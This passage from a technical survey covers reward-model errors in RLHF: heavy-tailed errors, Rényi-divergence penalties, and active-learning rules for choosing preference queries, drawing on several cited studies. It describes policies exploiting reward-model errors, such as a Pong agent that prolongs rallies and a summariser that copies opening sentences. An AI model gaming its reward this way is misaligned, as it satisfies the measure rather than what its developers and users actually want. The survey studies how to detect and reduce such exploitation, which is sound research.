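This is fairly good evidence that these two reward models had no extreme errors that were easy to exploit. It isn't conclusive, because the search covered a tiny part of more than $10^{2000}$ possible sequences. The measurements are also of the reward and not its error, which nobody can measure without the true reward. A light-tailed reward normally implies a light-tailed error, but heavy tails in the error and the true reward could in principle cancel.

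Light tails don't prevent ordinary overoptimisation either. Gao and colleagues saw the gold reward fall, which the hopeful theorem rules out when error is independent and light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that error and true reward are not independent. In one of their examples, the true reward has a standard normal distribution. The proxy is exactly right when the true reward is outside the range from −1 to 1, and has normally distributed noise with a variance of 4 inside it. The proxy is unbiased at every level of true reward, and its error is light-tailed. But replies with extreme proxy scores nearly always come from the noisy range, so their average true reward can't rise beyond 1, however strict the selection. The errors that Eisenstein and colleagues found are also dependent, since the reward models overrated particular kinds of reply.

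If a reward has heavy tails, capping it removes the extreme scores. Kwa and colleagues warn that capping can cause other errors where extreme outcomes matter. For example, a trading system with capped rewards has no incentive to avoid a very large loss.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, keep the reward and change the penalty. They replace the KL divergence with the Rényi divergence of order $\alpha > 1$:

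$$D_\alpha(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \frac{1}{\alpha - 1}\log \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right)^{\alpha-1}\right]$$

The KL divergence averages the logarithm of the probability ratio, so a huge ratio on a very rare reply adds little. The Rényi divergence averages a power of the ratio and then takes the logarithm. The Rényi divergence of order 2 is 11.5 and 18.4 nats for the two policies in the table, so the more extreme hack now receives the larger penalty.

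They prove that limiting this divergence also limits the expected reward for a family of distributions whose tails fall like $e^{-t^\theta}$. They also show that the highest reward among $N$ replies can grow as $(\log N)^{1/\theta}$, up to a constant. For 12,500 replies, $(\log N)^{1/\theta}$ is about 3 with normal-like tails ($\theta = 2$), 9 with exponential tails ($\theta = 1$) and 89 with heavy tails ($\theta = 0.5$).

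In experiments, higher-order Rényi penalties reduced extreme rewards and kept the proxy closer to the gold reward than a KL penalty did. Some of these experiments used rewards deliberately made heavy-tailed, and others attacked the reward model with chosen tokens. The results show that the penalty works when extreme errors are present, but the experiments did not measure how often ordinary reward models have such errors.

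## Asking for new feedback where the model is uncertain

Pessimism is meant to keep the policy away from a reward model's errors, but it doesn't correct them. Developers who can still reach human raters can use the uncertainty estimate to choose what to ask them next, which is called active learning. They estimate the uncertainty of many possible comparisons, send the most useful ones to raters, refit the reward model on the enlarged dataset, and repeat until the labeling budget runs out.

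Christiano and colleagues ran this loop while the policy was training. They drew ten times as many pairs of clips as they meant to show, had three reward models predict the winner of each pair, and sent raters the tenth on which the predictions varied most. They also asked for labels less often as training went on, halving the rate each time the number of training steps doubled. This schedule gave the reward model a good start and saved some labels for behaviour the policy would learn only later.

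### Rules for choosing a pair

Suppose a reward model estimates the reward gap in a candidate pair as $m$, with standard deviation $s$. It predicts that the favourite will get a share $p = \sigma(m)$ of the votes, and one vote on the pair would add weight $w = p(1-p)$ to the likelihood curvature.

The simplest rule, uncertainty sampling, picks the pair whose predicted share is closest to 50%. It ignores $s$ altogether. Ensemble disagreement picks the pair whose predicted share varies most between members, and for small $s$ that variation is about $ws$. Expected information gain measures how much a vote should narrow the uncertainty about all the parameters together, which in the Gaussian approximation is

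$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log(1 + w s^2)$$

A more selective rule starts from a difference in features $z$ that the developer cares about, such as the difference between the policy's current replies and its original ones. A vote on a pair with feature difference $x$ lowers the Laplace variance of that reward difference, $z^\top H^{-1} z$, by

$$\frac{w\,(z^\top H^{-1}x)^2}{1 + w\,x^\top H^{-1}x}$$

Each of these rules can choose a different pair. In the made-up example below, each pair differs in one feature, and the errors in the four features are independent. Training has lengthened the policy's replies by four times the length difference in the last pair, and the developer wants to know whether people like the longer replies.

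| Pair differs in | Gap $m$ | $s$ | Predicted share | Disagreement (points) | Information (nats) | Fall in target variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formality | 0 | 0.1 | 50% | 2.5 | 0.001 | 0 |
| Humour | 0.5 | 0.5 | 62% | 11.8 | 0.029 | 0 |
| Medical detail | 2.5 | 1.0 | 92% | 7.0 | 0.034 | 0 |
| Length | 1.0 | 0.3 | 73% | 5.9 | 0.009 | 0.025 |

Uncertainty sampling selects formality, disagreement selects humour, and information gain selects medical detail, where the gap is least certain. Only votes on length help answer the developer's question. One such vote barely reduces the target variance of 1.44, and halving it would take about 57.

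The formality pair shows that a near-tie can occur even when the model has little left to learn. People are divided about formality, and the model already predicts this. Another vote would reduce the pair's standard deviation of 0.1 by only about 0.0001. A developer who keeps choosing near-ties may use the whole budget on questions like this.

### The early record

In the first tests of active questions, Christiano and colleagues compared choosing questions by model disagreement with choosing them at random, using simulated labels on simulated robot tasks and Atari games. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022) reports that using disagreement helped in around three quarters of the tasks and made results worse in some of the others.

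Gleave and Irving then tried active learning on a language model with 417 million parameters. They had 92,858 human comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts, and used each rule to choose 4,096 whose labels would be revealed, picking one pair at a time from 16 random candidates. Over five training seeds, neither uncertainty sampling nor either of two rules based on an ensemble did significantly better than random choice.

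They suspected that near-ties had made uncertainty sampling fail, since human disagreement varied a lot between pairs and was often large enough to mask the model's own lack of knowledge. This doesn't explain why the ensemble rules also failed, so they trained a reward model on all the comparisons, treated its predictions as the truth, and checked whether an ensemble trained on fewer labels disagreed most where it was most wrong. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.25 with three members and at most 0.36 with 42. If the two are roughly jointly normal, a correlation of 0.36 means that the pair with more disagreement also has the larger error about 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

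The ensemble's average predictions were well calibrated even though the disagreement among its members was not informative. Gleave and Irving attribute this to a lack of variety, because they fine-tuned every member from the same pretrained model. They also note that they tested only summaries and took all the questions from an existing pool. New pairs written for the purpose might have been more informative.

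### Questions about behaviour the policy has not reached

In the length example, a comparison far from the existing data can reveal a large error. The 10,000 votes on short answers gave the line $0.9x$ with a standard deviation of about $0.1x$. If the developer compares $x = 0$ with a longer answer, the disagreement $ws$ is largest when the longer answer is at about $x = 1.7$. The model predicts that 82% of people will prefer that answer, but only 56% do. With a hundred votes on this comparison, the gap would be about five standard errors. If the model also has $x^2$ as a feature, refitting it to all the votes puts the peak at about $x = 1$, give or take 0.14.

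The old votes compared answers too close together to locate the peak. The uncertainty estimate was also much too small, at 0.17 for an actual error of 1.3. It still led to a good question because it increased with $x$. But the method can only ask about answers of that length if the policy writes them, and it may not do so early in training.

Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, avoid this problem by constructing behaviour instead of waiting for it. They train a model of how an environment works, and then search for an imagined trajectory $\tau$ that maximises

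$$J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau)$$

Here $J$ measures how useful it would be to ask the user about the trajectory, and $p$ measures how plausible the trajectory is. The method uses four versions of $J$, which respectively favour trajectories with high disagreement within an ensemble, high predicted reward, low predicted reward, and greater distance from trajectories already labelled. The user labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral.

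Searching for high predicted reward doesn't depend on the uncertainty estimate. If every member of the ensemble wrongly gives some behaviour a high score, a disagreement rule will skip it, but this search may show it to the user before any policy has learned it. Reddy and colleagues added the distance rule partly because the uncertainty of a neural reward model is hard to estimate.

Reddy and colleagues ran one experiment on a navigation task with a trap in the corner opposite the agent's starting point. For the final test, they moved the agent to the trap's corner. When the questions were about imagined trajectories, the reward model learned to recognise every unsafe state and the agent never entered the trap. When the questions came only from behaviour in the training environment, the reward model never learned about the trap and the agent failed 75% of the time. The result shows what the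 method can do in a favourable case, because the researchers designed the task so that ordinary behaviour would miss the trap, and a program stood in for the user.

### Choosing which replies to compare

A language model can write new replies for raters to compare, so the developer can change how it writes them instead of searching a pool. Feng and colleagues do this with PILAF, which needs no explicit uncertainty estimate. It uses the implicit reward from direct preference optimisation,

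$$r(y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

and defines two variants of the current policy:

$$\pi^{+}(y) \propto \pi(y)\,e^{r(y)}, \qquad \pi^{-}(y) \propto \pi(y)\,e^{-r(y)}$$

Half the time, both replies come from $\pi$. Otherwise, one comes from $\pi^+$, which amplifies the changes training has made so far, and the other from $\pi^-$, which partly reverses them. With $\beta = 0.1$, a reply that training has made 22,000 times as probable has an implicit reward of 1. Before normalisation, $\pi^+$ multiplies that reply's current probability by 2.7 and $\pi^-$ divides it by 2.7.

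Feng and colleagues prove that, for an idealised version of PILAF, the bound on the error in the parameters is tightest in the directions where the policy's true objective curves most sharply at its maximum. If the objective is 100 times as curved in one direction as in another, the bound on the error variance is 100 times smaller in the more curved direction. The expected loss from each direction is then about the same, so votes are not wasted on parameters that hardly affect the policy.

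The PILAF paper tests the practical version of its method on an 8-billion-parameter model, with a strong reward model providing the labels. With labels collected in large rounds, PILAF reached a reward of −9.80 at a KL divergence of 25.0, compared with −10.16 at 35.2 when both replies came from the current policy. It reached the other methods' final rewards with about 40% less training, and so with fewer labels. With labels collected at every training step, the final rewards were nearly equal (−4.88 and −4.96), but PILAF's KL divergence was 15.4 instead of 21.5. PILAF takes about 1.5 times as much computation on average to generate a pair of replies. The model that supplied the labels also scored the results, so the experiment doesn't show that people would prefer the final replies.

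Cercola and colleagues use their last-layer Laplace approximation to choose which two of several replies to a prompt to compare. They draw one set of plausible rewards from the Gaussian and pick the reply with the highest reward first. The second can be another strong reply, the one that makes the comparison's outcome most uncertain, or one that balances these two criteria. The table gives the resulting reward models' accuracy on new comparisons.

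| Choice of replies | 1,400 comparisons | 3,500 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Both at random | 56.1% | 54.9% |
| Most uncertain rival | 59.6% | 58.7% |
| Equal mixture | 59.7% | 61.6% |
| Strong rival | 59.3% | 63.5% |

All the active rules beat random choice, but it isn't clear that uncertainty was the reason. At 1,400 comparisons, the rules for choosing the second reply did about equally well. At 3,500, the best rule did not use uncertainty to choose the second reply, although it still used a random draw from the Gaussian to choose the first. The larger experiment was run only once, and random choice did slightly worse in it than in the smaller one despite having 2.5 times as many comparisons, so differences of a few points may be noise. Another reward model took the place of the human rater, and Cercola and colleagues did not measure whether the more accurate reward models produced better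 policies.

### Seeking uncertainty on purpose

A policy has to try some uncertain behaviour to reveal where its reward model is wrong, but a pessimistic reward discourages this. *UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds a bonus for uncertainty while feedback is still available. A simulated robot arm plans movements that maximise predicted reward plus uncertainty about the reward, the environment and the value of later states. The method then ranks pairs of recorded movements by a combination of predicted preference and reward uncertainty, and requests feedback on the highest-ranked pairs. Once the limit on questions is reached, the arm follows an ordinary learned policy instead of the planner.

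On ten manipulation tasks with simulated labels, the full method's success rate averaged 76.1% over the course of training, compared with 62.6% for a version that did not use uncertainty to plan or to choose questions. Two earlier methods scored 60.8% and 61.6%. Removing only the reward bonus from the planner lowered the average to 75.5%, so most of the benefit came from elsewhere. Removing the rule for choosing questions lowered it to 69.3%. These comparisons used five seeds per task, and some tasks showed the opposite result. On a door-opening task, choosing the pairs with the least predictable winners gave an average success rate of 0.1%, compared with 70.7% for the full method.

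Optimism, which rewards uncertainty, suits simulations because the simulated arm can make a mistake, get an unfavourable label and try again. A deployed system might do real damage while looking for labels. A developer can sensibly reward uncertainty while collecting feedback, then penalise it when training the policy that will be deployed.

### Sending uncertain cases to a stronger judge

Uncertainty can also determine which cases to send to a more expensive judge. In *Uncertainty and Influence Aware Reward Model Refinement for Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained a policy on the average of three reward models and saved all its replies. They kept the half on which the reward models disagreed most, and from those, the half whose gradients suggested the most influence on the policy. GPT-4 scored each remaining reply from 1 to 5, and they converted the scores to each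 reward model's scale. They then refitted the reward models and trained the policy again.

The closest baseline refitted the reward models on an equally large random selection that GPT-4 had also scored. A larger reward model then judged the final policies:

| Reward model size | Test | Random selection | Uncertainty and influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | Helpful | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| 2B | Harmless | 0.61 | 0.80 |
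| 7B | Helpful | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| 7B | Harmless | 0.71 | 0.88 |

Selection helped in all four cases, and GPT-4 also preferred the resulting replies. Sun and colleagues report that using both criteria worked better than using either alone. However, they calculated influence with preferred replies from the dataset's test sets. If they also took the final test prompts from those sets, the selection had an unfair advantage over random choice.

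A stronger judge can correct errors only in the pairs it is sent. Suppose a reward model ranks 100 of 1,000 pairs wrongly, and 60 of those errors are among the 250 pairs with the most uncertainty. A perfect judge of those 250 pairs would correct 60 errors with a quarter of the judgments needed to check every pair. It would miss the other 40 because they are in pairs where the reward model seemed confident, which were not sent to the judge.

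### Errors that active questions miss

An error that every ensemble member shares produces no disagreement, so a disagreement rule doesn't select questions to expose it. More rounds of feedback don't necessarily help, because the new votes can reduce uncertainty about the questions the developer asked without correcting the shared error.

People can also give poor answers when asked about unusual behaviour. Reddy and colleagues found that a low $\lambda$, which allows implausible trajectories, was essential in the navigation task. In a car-racing game, restricting queries to trajectories that could really happen worked best, and they note that people may struggle to interpret unrealistic ones. Christiano and colleagues let raters say they couldn't compare two clips and discarded those pairs, so asking about very strange behaviour might produce few usable labels. In Q*bert, their agent failed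 to beat the first level with human feedback, possibly because the short clips were confusing.

Highly technical replies raise the same difficulty, since a rater who can't follow a proof may judge its style. If a rater's reliability falls from 1 to 0.5, a vote on a near-tie carries a quarter of the information. The selection rules above treat every rater as equally reliable on every pair, so they overrate questions that people find hard. Shared mistakes are worse, because more votes don't remove them. Gleave and Irving describe an experiment by Ziegler and colleagues with 60,000 comparisons of summaries, in which the model learned to copy the opening sentences of an article. Ziegler and colleagues attributed this to raters under time pressure, who favoured copied text because it was likely to be accurate.

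### Relabelling what the policy writes now

A developer can update the reward model without an uncertainty estimate by sampling the current policy's replies at random, collecting new judgements on them and refitting the model. This keeps the labels close to the policy's current behaviour, which changes with every update. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their labels at the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the true goal. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long, repetitive rallies. Collecting new labels during training helped prevent such failures, but choosing questions by disagreement between reward models had mixed effects.

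Relabelling a random sample of replies finds errors in proportion to how often the policy exploits them, even if every reward model is confident. If half the policy's replies contain unnecessary lists, about half of the sample will too, and raters' labels will show whether they like them. A random sample can miss rarer errors. If 1% of replies exploit some error, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none of them. If an uncertainty estimate puts all of those replies in its most uncertain tenth, 100 replies drawn from that tenth will contain about 10 of them, but they will contain none if the estimate rates all of those replies as certain.

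New labels don't guarantee a better policy either. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, randomly relabelling a quarter of the replies changed the scores of ordinary PPO by between −0.03 and 0.02. Random relabelling also can't cover behaviour the policy never produces, such as entering the trap in Reddy and colleagues' navigation task.

Dividing the budget between random and chosen questions protects against some of these failures. The random questions also measure how accurate the reward model is on the policy's current replies, which the chosen questions can't do directly because they overrepresent difficult cases. With 200 random comparisons and an accuracy of 80%, the standard error is about 3 percentage points. After the next large policy update, the developer needs a new random sample, since the old one contains replies that the policy may no longer produce.
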